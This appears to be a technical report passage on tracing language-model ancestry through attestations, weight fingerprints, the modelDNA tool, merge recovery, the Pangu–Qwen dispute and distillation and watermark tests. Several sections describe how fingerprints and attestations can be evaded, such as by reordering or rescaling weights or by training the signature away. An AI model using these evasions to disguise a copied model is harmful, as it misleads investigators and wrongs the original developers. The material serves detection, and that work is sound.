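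A training attestation is a signed statement that a particular computing job read files with certain hashes and wrote a new file with another hash. If Company 3 rents its machines and the cloud company signs the statement, a buyer doesn't have to rely on Company 3's word. Attestations can also form a chain, because B's hash should be the same in Company 2's attestation, where B is the output, and in Company 3's, where it is an input.

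Attestation does not cover what happened before the job began. As Horwitz and colleagues explain, reordering the neurons inside a model changes the stored weights without changing what the model does. Company 3 could reorder B on its own computer, which would give the file a new hash, and then start the attested job from the reordered copy. The attestation would accurately record an input that matches no entry in the register. This would expose a gap that an ordinary declaration would not have shown, though it would not identify B. Attestation helps less with distillation, because it can record the hash of the training text but cannot show which model wrote the text.

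For long chains, where voluntary disclosure fails, Xu and colleagues recommend attestation and compulsory derivation records kept by the hub, though they concede that the technology is immature. Attestation would also be harder for some developers than others. A company training on rented machines could get its cloud provider to sign an attestation, but somebody merging two models on a home computer has no independent witness. Requiring attestations only for large training runs would exempt hobbyists, but declarations for models like D would still depend on their makers' honesty.

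## Reading ancestry from a model's weights

Even when a publisher leaves a parent off a model card, the published weights usually resemble the parent's closely. Anyone with both sets of weights can measure the resemblance without the publisher's help. Researchers call a measurement that stays similar from parent to descendant a fingerprint. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that present one.

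### Why the resemblance lasts

If two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices started from different random numbers, the cosine similarity between their lists of 16.8 million entries will typically differ from zero by only about 0.0002, because the positive and negative products cancel. A fine-tuned matrix is its parent's matrix plus a small change. If the change is a tenth as long as the original and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between parent and child is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

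Long further training can change the weights far more than this. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why a trace of ancestry can still remain. Rotating the internal coordinates in which the layers exchange information changes the weights but not the model's outputs. Such a rotation therefore leaves the training error unchanged, and training moves the weights only in directions that change the error. As a result, the model keeps the coordinates it got from its random initialization.

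The argument holds exactly only for idealised training. AdamW, a common training method, does not fully meet the argument's assumptions, but Zhang and Goldstein still found strong matches between models separated by trillions of tokens of further training.

They also tested whether similar training data could produce a false match. They trained four small models, using two random starts and two datasets. Models with the same start matched, while models with different starts did not, even when trained on the same data. A match is therefore evidence of a common starting point, but that point need not be a trained model. Two companies that happened to start training from the same random numbers would also match, although neither copied anything and Cisco's definition of descent would not count their models as related.

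### Four signals

Most current language models are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The main matrices in the attention part are called query, key, value and output. In the feed-forward part, one matrix feeds a set of hidden neurons and another combines their results. The fingerprints measure different properties of these matrices.

The simplest is the cosine similarity of the weights themselves. For two lists of weights a and b,

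cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

*modelDNA* compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with its parent and got a score of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The measure requires models of the same shape, with each weight still in its original position. Unrelated models can also score higher than 0.003. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, measured 0.089 between Llama 2 and the independently trained OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral.

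Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each matrix to one number, the standard deviation of its entries. For a given type of attention matrix M, this gives one value per layer,

σₗ = std(Mₗ)

and the values form a curve from the first layer to the last. The method rescales each curve to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then computes the correlation between two models' curves. If one model has more layers, it stretches the shorter curve to fit. Reordering a matrix's entries does not affect their standard deviation, and the curves often keep their shape through long further training. Their weakness is that a whole matrix contributes a single point, so the comparison rests on a few dozen points per curve.

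Singular values contain more detail. Any matrix can turn a ball into a stretched ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. In the standard decomposition

W = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe the directions of the axes, and Σ contains their lengths. Rotating the coordinates changes U and V but not Σ. *modelDNA* compares the 32 largest singular values in a sample of layers. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) combines all of a matrix's singular values into one number, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), where each σ here is a singular value, and compares how that number varies across layers. Its score stayed at 0.999 or above after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, merging, and pruning that deleted up to 30% of a model's weights, smallest first.

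Chen and colleagues also compare the directions in U, which change more readily. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of a set of 52,000 instructions, this second score fell to 0.976, and to 0.889 with the full set. The score could therefore help estimate how much a modifier changed a model, though 4-bit quantization alone lowered it to 0.357.

Centered residual signatures, the method that Thakur and Khoury propose, are built to withstand rearrangement. For each layer they multiply the two feed-forward matrices to get

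M = W_out · W_in

This product is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron, and the order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. Training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) in every model, related or not. The method removes it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. If M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), then tr(M)/d is −2, and R has rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The lineage score is the cosine similarity between two models' versions of R, averaged over matching layers. In a test on small language models, removing the shared component reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

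Meta's chat version scored 0.995 against Llama 2, and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored only 0.336, but seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored below 0.001.

| Signal | Usually survives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | fine-tuning, quantization | needs matching shapes and positions |
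| Standard-deviation curves | fine-tuning, long further training, reordering | unrelated models can have similar curves |
| Singular values | fine-tuning, quantization, pruning, rotation | rescaling neurons changes them |
| Centered residual signatures | fine-tuning, quantization, pruning, reordering, rescaling | needs the same depth and width, and long further training weakens it |

### From file to verdict

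Two independent developers released *modelDNA*, a tool that anyone can run on a laptop, in July 2026. A user enters the name of a Hugging Face model and gets a verdict in about two minutes. The tool combines cosine similarity, standard-deviation curves and singular values with a fourth signal, taken from the small lists of scaling factors and offsets that accompany the large matrices.

The main file format on the site begins with a short header that lists each matrix, its shape and its position in the file. The tool reads the header and then downloads only the pieces it needs. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads between 100 and 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

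The tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each large matrix, or 524,288 numbers per matrix. It chooses the positions with a fixed formula that depends on the matrix's role, layer and size, but not on its contents. It samples models of the same shape in the same places, so it can compare their samples number by number. With this many numbers, the sampling error in a cosine similarity near zero is about 0.001.

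The fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes. The tool compares it with stored fingerprints of 37 foundation models, including some, such as OpenLLaMA, that are easy to mistake for relatives of another model.

A logistic formula then turns the four average similarities, s₁ to s₄, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₃s₃ + c₄s₄))

The developers set the constants c₀ to c₄ using artificial families of models whose ancestry they knew. They do not allow c₁ to c₄ to be negative, so a higher similarity can never lower the probability. If the tool cannot compute one of the similarities, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing data cannot push a model towards a match.

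The tool reports a match only when p is at least 0.90. If p is between 0.50 and 0.90, it returns "same family, unresolved". It also reports a tie when two candidates from one family have probabilities within 0.03 of each other, as can happen with successive versions of Mistral. Two strong matches from different families produce the verdict "likely merge". The other possible verdicts are exact copy, quantized copy, fine-tune, same lineage (for heavier further training), no match and insufficient evidence.

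These rules reflect the developers' view that a false accusation is worse than a missed parent. The tool marks a publisher's claim as inconsistent only if the publisher named a parent and the weights strongly contradict that claim, so an empty parent field never triggers a warning. That is sensible for a public tool, but a regulator looking for a dangerous backdoor might prefer a lower threshold, because it could test the extra candidates before acting.

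### Results on documented models

The developers tested the tool on 15 real models whose makers had documented the parents in reports, release notes or model cards. They did not rely on Hugging Face's parent labels, which the tool is meant to check. They scored 13 of the models against eight candidate parents, and the true parent ranked first every time. None of the 107 unrelated pairs reached the 0.90 threshold.

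The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, for an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma. The highest for an unrelated pair was 0.660, which would have produced an unresolved verdict. The gap is wide, but the test is small. Even if all 107 pairs were independent, zero errors would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of almost 3%, which would matter a great deal in a search of millions of models. The same models also appear in several pairs, so the pairs are not fully independent. The developers advise trusting the rankings more than the exact probabilities.

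They set aside the other two models because they expected the tool to perform poorly on them. One was a copy quantized in a format the tool cannot unpack. The tool gave no firm verdict on it but still ranked the right parent first. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers stacked layers from the 32-layer Mistral 7B to build a 48-layer model. The tool returned "no match" with a note that the layer counts differed. A reader who saw only the verdict could wrongly conclude that SOLAR was independent, so "insufficient evidence" would have been a better label.

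The tool can also find the right parent but misidentify the relationship. It classified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, as a quantized copy because fine-tuning had left its weights with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the parent's. This error hardly matters for a security warning, but it would matter a lot under a rule that treats people who modify a model differently from people who only compress it.

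### Recovering the recipe of a merge

*modelDNA* can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Let y be the sampled weights of the merged model, x₀ those of the base, and x₁, x₂, … those of the candidate parents. Because most merges are close to a weighted average, y should be close to a weighted sum of the x's, with coefficients that add up to one. This holds for samples as well as whole matrices, as long as the tool samples every model in the same places.

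Fitting these weights directly works badly, because all the parents are fine-tunes of one base and their weights are almost parallel. Since the shares add up to one, the tool can subtract the base from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

It then uses least squares to find the shares βᵢ that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The base's own share is the remainder, 1 − Σβᵢ.

Take models with just two weights each. The base is (10, 20), the parents are (11, 20) and (10, 22), and the merged model is (10.6, 20.8). The two parents have a cosine similarity of 0.997, so they look almost the same. After subtracting the base, the parents become (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are perpendicular, and the merged model becomes (0.6, 0.8). The equation is now

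(0.6, 0.8) = β₁(1, 0) + β₂(0, 2)

so β₁ is 0.6 and β₂ is 0.4. They add up to one, which leaves nothing for the base. A check on the original numbers confirms this, since 0.6 × (11, 20) + 0.4 × (10, 22) = (10.6, 20.8).

Real models give hundreds of thousands of equations for a handful of unknown shares, and no set of shares fits them all exactly. Almost any mixture of close relatives will also fit fairly well. To decide whether a model is a merge, the tool calculates the fraction of the best single parent's error that the mixture removes. In the two-weight example, the mixture removes all of the error. A merge that was later fine-tuned scores around 0.4, while a model that is only a sibling of one candidate scores around 0.25, because an extra parent always improves the fit a little by chance. The tool reports a merge only if the score is 0.30 or above.

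The developers checked the method on three models with known histories.

| Model | Documented origin | Shares recovered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | merge of two parents, in shares that vary by layer | 64.4% and 35.6% overall | merge |
| Monarch-7B | merge of three parents, 36%, 34% and 30% | 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% | ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | direct descendant of Monarch-7B | 100% Monarch-7B | single parent |

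For NeuralPipe, the tool also recovered how each parent's share changed from layer to layer. Its estimates correlated with the published recipe at 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices. The visible error in the feed-forward estimates was at the first layer, where the two parents are too similar for any method to separate.

The tool estimated each parent's share of Monarch to within about one percentage point but did not certify the model as a merge. The merging method had randomly dropped some of each parent's changes, and two of the parents were very similar, so the mixture's error was only 22% lower than the best single parent's. Lowering the threshold enough to certify Monarch would also certify ordinary siblings as merges. The tool does not try to identify merges that change the number of layers.

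A bigger difficulty is that the user has to supply the candidates. Suppose an investigator decomposes D, the hobbyist's equal merge of C and S, but has never heard of C and enters B instead. If the companies' changes to the weights are roughly perpendicular, the fit will give B a share of one half, because D contains half of Company 2's changes. The investigator would then contact Company 2 and miss Company 3. The developers saw the same effect when they left out AlphaMonarch's true parent and the fit gave one of AlphaMonarch's grandparents a share of 44%. The remaining error was large enough that the tool did not classify AlphaMonarch as a merge, but the shares still looked plausible.

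### Rearranged and heavily altered models

Thakur and Khoury tested how well fingerprints work when someone disguises a model by rearranging its weights. They took 52 pairs of small networks with known ancestry and disguised the descendants in several ways, including reordering and rescaling their weights. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

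The centered residual signatures stayed at 1.0 in every version of the test. Cosine similarity fell to 0.80 in the hardest versions, and a comparison of singular values fell to 0 whenever the disguise included rescaling. On the instruction-tuned versions of four public models, reordering removed more than 93% of the cosine signal but changed the residual score by less than one ten-millionth.

The last result is less impressive than it looks because the algebra guarantees it. In a harder version of the test, the rearranged networks were fine-tuned, and the signatures still separated every pair. In another experiment, an attacker tried to train the signature away. Lowering it to the detection threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. The networks were small, and Thakur and Khoury do not claim that the losses would be similar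 elsewhere.

*modelDNA* protects only partially against such disguises. If the direct similarities are low but the singular values match, it reports an anomaly that warrants further investigation. *modelDNA* acknowledges that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust, and it does not claim to withstand an opponent with enough computing power to retrain a model.

Other recent methods also aim to survive rearrangement. In tests involving four public models, *FNF* (2026) still found the shared origin of related models after reordering and rescaling. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, and reports that the resulting fingerprint survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and deliberate attacks.

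Zhang and Goldstein use a different approach, which also works when models differ in size or split text into different tokens. Every language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. Their method finds the rotation that best aligns two models' tables and measures how close it is to a simple reordering of the columns. The closeness, c, can be at most n, the number of columns. For unrelated models the rotation should be random, which gives an approximate upper limit on the probability of a match this good arising by chance:

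p ≤ n! · e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! allows for every possible reordering. In one test, researchers deleted the 896-column embedding table of a small Qwen model and retrained the model with a different set of tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, too low to count as evidence, because the limit is below one only when c exceeds about 102. After 12 billion tokens, c was 325.9 and the limit was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

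This number rules out only a coincidence between two random starts, not a mislabelled file, a programming error or a shared random start, all of which are vastly more likely than one in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶. Thakur and Khoury calibrate their score by comparing it with scores for independent models. If a suspect scores higher than all n of them, the p-value is at most 1/(n + 1). With seven independent models of the same shape as Llama 2, the lowest p-value this method can give is one in eight, even for a score of 0.996. The evidence from the weights is much stronger than that, but the gap between the two figures shows how much a p-value depends on its assumptions.

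*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) presents the newest method, which can also compare models with different sizes and vocabularies. The method describes what each layer does in terms of the tokens shared by both models, and expresses the difference between the models as an angle. The angle is 0 for identical models and close to a right angle (1.571 radians) for unrelated ones. The median was 0.141 for fine-tunes, but 1.441 for models that had been through long continued pretraining, which is close to the range for unrelated models.

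On a benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, Spanner had an AUROC of 0.991, slightly behind the method designed by the benchmark's makers. One of its two misses was probably a labelling error in the benchmark. The other was Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained by distillation. Spanner's value for this pair was 1.565, no different from that of an unrelated pair, while Zhang and Goldstein's method detected the relationship. Their method also identified which Mistral layers SOLAR's makers had used, in a case where *modelDNA* found no match. A negative result from a single method is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent.

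Ritch used Spanner to check 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, and two of the models appeared unrelated to their labelled parents. Several others were labelled with a close relative of their apparent parent. Eight models from one set of experiments were labelled as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B, but their weights were about a hundred times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before instruction tuning. If somebody found a fault that Alibaba had introduced during instruction tuning, the makers of these eight models would receive an unnecessary warning through the register. Ritch did not choose the models at random, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole site.

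Checks like this are now cheap. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with one another takes about 17 hours and $30 of rented computing, not counting the downloads. The method that ranked first on the benchmark would need 86 days for the same job.

### Pangu and Qwen

A public dispute in July 2025 showed how easily people can misread a single similarity score. Huawei had just released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights that it said it had trained from scratch. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI published the paper by Yoon and colleagues, who argued that Huawei had built Pangu by upcycling Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying a model's weights into a larger design and training it further.

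The main evidence was the correlation between the two models' standard-deviation curves, which was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and reported that most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. By comparison, 0.927 looked like strong evidence of copying, and the paper accused Huawei of plagiarism and of fabricating its technical report.

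Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* noted, but an archived copy survived.

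The background range was the weak point. Chen and colleagues later applied the same measure to 27 pairs of models from different developers. More than half scored above 0.7, and five scored above 0.927, including the pair Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at 0.952. Their program may differ slightly from the original, but these scores mean that 0.927 is not remarkable in itself. Two curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly, whatever the origin of the models.

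The measure is still useful for identifying ordinary fine-tunes. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark for this task. The two findings are compatible because ordinary fine-tunes score almost exactly 1. All 20 that Chen and colleagues measured scored 0.997 or above, so a high threshold easily separates them from unrelated models. Pangu, at 0.927, is well below that level. But if Huawei had copied a model and then trained it on 13 trillion tokens, the amount given in its report, that model might also have drifted below the threshold. Pangu's score is therefore consistent both with the two companies' models being independent and with Yoon and colleagues' accusation.

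zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that the accusers also pointed to a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. That is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code. It does not show that Huawei reused the weights, and Huawei said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Zhang and Goldstein, whose method is much less prone to this kind of coincidence, list Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

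A better inquiry would have measured several different kinds of signal and compared each with the same signal in many unrelated models of similar design. *modelDNA* now prints the background range beside every score, and its developers cite this dispute as the reason. They also word each result as a finding that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, without accusing anyone.

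An earlier case, from June 2024, was easier to resolve. Investigators showed that the makers of Llama3-V, a model that interprets images, had copied much of it from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models' names refer to Llama 3, which suggests a common base, so a general resemblance between their weights would have proved little. Zhang and Goldstein describe more specific evidence from testers who asked about rare inscriptions on oracle bones, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and checked the answers for the matching modern characters. A common base would not easily explain such a rare skill, but the test works only for somebody who knows which skill to look for.

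### What weights cannot show

All of these methods need the weights of both models, so they can't test a closed model unless its developer lets somebody examine it. Without that access, an outsider who suspects that a company's online service runs on a modified open model can't use them. Comparison with a reference set is also limited to parents in the set. *modelDNA*'s set contains foundation models, so a scan of C would probably identify A, if A were included, but it would miss B and therefore Company 2's involvement.

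The direction of descent is also hard to establish. Most similarity scores don't depend on the order in which two models are compared, so a high score for models B and C fits three histories: C came from B, B came from C, or both came from a third model, A. Release dates help, but a company may have used a model privately long before publishing it. Ritch tested whether the middle model in a documented chain of three was closer to each end than the ends were to each other. In two collections of models, this held for 64% and 81% of the chains. Reconstructing the order of a long chain from weights alone would therefore produce many mistakes.

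Someone might also falsely claim that their model is the parent of a successful one, to take credit or demand payment. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such claims. The test calculates the difference between the supposed parent and child, builds a third model from that difference, and checks on a set of inputs whether the knowledge of the child and the third model together accounts for the parent's. The claimant must also supply evidence that an impostor is unlikely to have, including the random weights from which the parent's training began. Passing the test is necessary for parentage but not sufficient.

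These methods cannot detect distillation when the student starts from new random weights. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, such students scored 0.002 against their teachers, about the same as unrelated models. Ritch's angles for student-teacher pairs had a median of 1.568, the same as for unrelated models.

When a student starts from another model's weights, the fingerprint identifies that model, not the teacher. Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the Qwen model that DeepSeek built it from and found a singular-value score of 0.999. A scan would correctly trace the weights to Alibaba but would not show that the model had learned from R1. In the imaginary chain, a scan of E would find no related models. Any technical evidence that E learned from D has to come from E's outputs.

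## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

Weights cannot link E to D, and ordinary text has no label naming the model that wrote it. Anyone who suspects Company 4 of training one model on the other's outputs has to compare the text E and D produce, or the probabilities they assign to possible next words.

Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs is harder than comparing weights. A student can have many teachers, and one model may rewrite another's text before the student trains on it. The possible teachers also resemble one another, since they have often learned from the same web pages or from each other's answers. A developer can also train on a model's text by accident, because people post chatbot answers online, which is how Claude 3's text got into Claude 4's training data. Even if investigators correctly found that E learned from D's text, they would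 not know from this whether Company 4 generated that text, bought it or found it on the web.

### Names, phrases and odd characters

The easiest evidence to collect is a model giving another model's name when asked what it is, since anyone who can chat with the model can check for this. But the web contains many conversations in which chatbots introduce themselves, so a model trained on web pages may repeat a famous chatbot's name even if its developer did not distill another model. A developer can also easily remove this sign by training the model to give the right name.

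Shared phrases are another popular clue. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They trained small models on about 1,000 answers each from a known teacher and kept the 19 students that improved at maths. They then tried to pick each student's teacher from four candidates by counting the word sequences that the student shared with each candidate. This identified the right teacher for every student of Meta's Llama 3.3, a third of those of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and none of those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

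Some habits are more distinctive, such as the unusual number of characters outside the basic English set that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use. Rawat and colleagues measured how much training had increased a model's preference for o1's answers with these characters intact over the same answers with the characters spelled out in plain code. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students of o1, and at most 0.037 for nine models that probably never learned from it.

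DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.94 on the same measure, about 13 times as high as any known student of o1. That score is too high to accept without question. Rawat and colleagues had to compare R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model, so the score may reflect every change in how DeepSeek's models write. They treat the test as a cue, not as standalone evidence.

### Models that answer alike

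A broader approach gives two models the same unfinished sentences and compares the tokens (words or parts of words) that each ranks as most likely to come next. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) used 250 prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and took each model's 20 most likely tokens. The score for a prompt is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of different tokens across the two lists. If two lists of 20 share 10 tokens, they contain 30 different tokens, and the score is 10/30, or 0.33. *TokenPrint* then subtracts the two models' overlap on mismatched prompts, since some common words appear on almost any list.

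Most of the results come from a layer just before the output, and reading it requires the model's weights. A version that uses only the five most likely output tokens is nearly as good at grouping related models, with an AUROC of 0.87, so outsiders could test closed models whose developers reveal those tokens.

| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|
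| same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| fine-tune and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| same family, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| no documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

The top row shows a serious problem with proving distillation this way. None of those three models, from a research series called Pythia, was derived from another, yet they resemble each other at least as much as a fine-tune resembles its parent. Models that other organisations trained on the same public text collection also resembled Pythia, scoring between 0.35 and 0.43 against it, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Two developers who collect the same web pages can therefore produce models that look as if one was distilled from the other.

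Wu and colleagues also tried to detect a model's teacher directly. They collected the first words of DeepSeek-V3's answers through its public service and measured how often 13 other models agreed with its most common choice. Two Qwen3 models that are not among DeepSeek's distilled models agreed 86% of the time, slightly more than any of the four distilled students. As a group, the students did not agree with V3 significantly more often than the other models did (p = 0.13). The test may be a little unfair to the method, because the students were trained on text from R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, rather than on text from V3 itself.

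In a more encouraging comparison, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with V3 69% of the time, and the version DeepSeek had made from it by distillation agreed 79% of the time. It is easier to see that a model has moved towards the teacher when the investigator also has the model from before the distillation.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

In an August 2026 study for Cisco and VAIL, Chang and colleagues compared the behaviour of 46 models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family with that of other developers' models. According to public documents, NVIDIA built 27 of the Nemotron models on Qwen weights, nine on Llama weights and ten on its own weights.

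To fingerprint a model, VAIL runs it on fixed text and uses the scores it gives to possible next tokens to compute a matrix that linearly approximates its behaviour. VAIL then records the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches certain directions. This requires the full set of scores, which in practice means an open-weight model. For each Nemotron model, VAIL found the 100 most similar models in a catalogue of 1,159 and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco made a similar count by comparing models by their weights, using the 15 nearest models in a catalogue of 184.

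| Nemotron models built on | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama weights | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *14.9%* | *12.0%* |

The 28.1% figure shows that inherited weights can still be detected from a model's behaviour after another company has retrained and renamed the model. Those models contain Qwen's weights, so the figure is not evidence about learning from outputs.

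The models built on NVIDIA's own weights are more informative. Qwen models are no more common among their neighbours by weights than in the catalogue as a whole, but they make up 20.4% of their neighbours by behaviour, against 14.9% of the catalogue. NVIDIA has documented that it uses Qwen models to produce synthetic training data, and training on that data would explain the difference. So would training on the same public text as Alibaba, or the different make-up of the two catalogues. The difference may also be due to chance, since the figures for the ten models ranged from 1% to 38%. The study tested the significance only of the order of the three groups, not of the difference between 20.4% and 14.9%.

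The Llama-based Nemotron models suggest that this fingerprint is not very sensitive to a model's teacher. Chang and colleagues note that some of these models may also have trained on text from Qwen, but Qwen models made up only 3.9% of their neighbours, barely more than the 2.2% for Meta's own models. If they did learn from Qwen, the training hardly moved them towards it, so a low score is poor evidence that a developer did not distil. A better experiment would train copies of one base model with and without Qwen's text and compare how close each group came to Qwen.

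### Testing one suspected teacher

To check for a particular teacher, an investigator can measure how well the suspect model predicts that teacher's text, since a model usually predicts text well if it trained on similar text. But some text is easy for every model to predict. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about models that handle images.

Rawat and colleagues deal with this by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same line. Let L be a model's average loss on a passage, which is lower the better the model predicts each token. The score for a candidate teacher is

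score = L(earlier model) − L(suspect)

averaged over many passages by that teacher. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.8 on GPT-OSS's text and 0.5 on Llama's. Llama looks like the teacher. But if the earlier model's losses were 1.2 and 0.6, the suspect has improved by 0.4 on GPT-OSS's text and by only 0.1 on Llama's, which points to GPT-OSS.

With the subtraction, the method found the right teacher for all 19 students, compared with only two without it, both among Llama's seven students. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the true teacher to rank first. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for each of seven published models trained on its outputs, although nobody outside DeepSeek knows exactly how six of those models were made.

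This test requires the suspect model's probabilities for a passage the investigator supplies, which are available with open weights but not through an ordinary chat window. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* reverses the test by measuring the teacher's confidence in the suspect's answers. This needs only text from the suspect, so it suits a company that owns the teacher.

The choice of earlier model also matters. Using the plain base version of Llama 3.2 3B for comparison completely hid GPT-OSS as the teacher of a student built on the instruction-tuned version. The imaginary model E has no earlier version. An investigator could substitute an older model by Company 4, but D's relatives C, S and A would probably write much like D, so the test might not tell them apart.

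A greater difficulty is that the best evidence lies in the teacher's reasoning, the long working-out that many models write before they answer. Developers of closed models now usually withhold this reasoning, partly to prevent distillation. When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method did not identify R1 for any of the seven models. Withholding the reasoning therefore deprives outside investigators of the text they need. According to Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) in *Watermark Basins*, determined copiers can still extract the hidden reasoning or get another model to reconstruct it from a summary.

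### When the real teacher is not on the list

Identifying the most likely teacher is easier than deciding whether the suspect model had one. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, for image models, that always returns the best-scoring candidate, so it names a teacher even if the suspect had none. Rawat and colleagues therefore measure how far the top candidate leads the runner-up, and report distillation only if the lead clearly exceeds a threshold on two separate sets of questions.

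The threshold does not transfer well. A threshold chosen on the laboratory students gave the right answer in 65 of 76 laboratory cases but in only 15 of 28 cases involving published models. When Rawat and colleagues instead set it using other students of R1, they got 26 of the 28 right and never identified another model as the source when R1 was missing from the list.

Results were worse when the threshold came only from students of other teachers. In 5 of 19 cases where the true teacher was missing from the list, the method then wrongly identified one of the remaining candidates as the teacher. An investigator looking into a new closed model would probably have to set the threshold this way, because nobody has a collection of that model's known students.

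The test gives suggestive results for models of unknown history. When Alibaba's QwQ-32B is compared with a preview version released before R1, the test ranks R1 as the most likely source, which fits the release dates. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it ranks R1 and the QwQ preview highest, which would mean that OpenAI had trained on its Chinese rivals' outputs. Rawat and colleagues suggest instead that all of these models may have picked up traits of OpenAI's o1, which itself scores low because its reasoning is hidden. A common source can easily look like a direct link. They call the GPT-OSS result highly uncertain because the only earlier OpenAI model they could use for comparison was GPT-2 XL. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study.

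Each student model in the laboratory experiments had one teacher and was trained on its outputs in a single final round. If a student is trained on answers that model X wrote and model Y rewrote, nobody knows yet which of the two this test would identify as the teacher.

### Marks in the teacher's text

A developer that expects others to copy its model can watermark the text the model generates. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probabilities. A watermark replaces the random draw with one that depends on a secret key and the last few tokens. The text reads normally, but over many words the choices follow a pattern that the holder of the key can check for. A model trained on enough watermarked text learns a faint version of the pattern.

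Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, a team at Meta, look for this pattern using only the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions. They calculate the direction in which training on those answers would push the weights of a small, unrelated model. They do the same for text that the teacher wrote under its real key, and for text that it wrote under 999 decoy keys that nobody has used before. After removing the directions that unmarked models have in common, they rank the keys by how closely each direction matches the suspect's. If k decoys match at least as well as the real key, then

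p = (1 + k) / 1000

If a model never learned from marked text, the real key would come first by chance in only about one test in 1,000. The big advantage over the other methods is that this false positive rate does not depend on guesses about how similar unrelated models are.

The team trained 1,200 student models, of 24 designs, on watermarked solutions to maths problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on only the last token, and 45% when it depended on the last three. An older test, which counts the tokens that the watermark key favours, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. Most of the students that the test missed had learned little maths, so they would have been of little use to someone copying a model.

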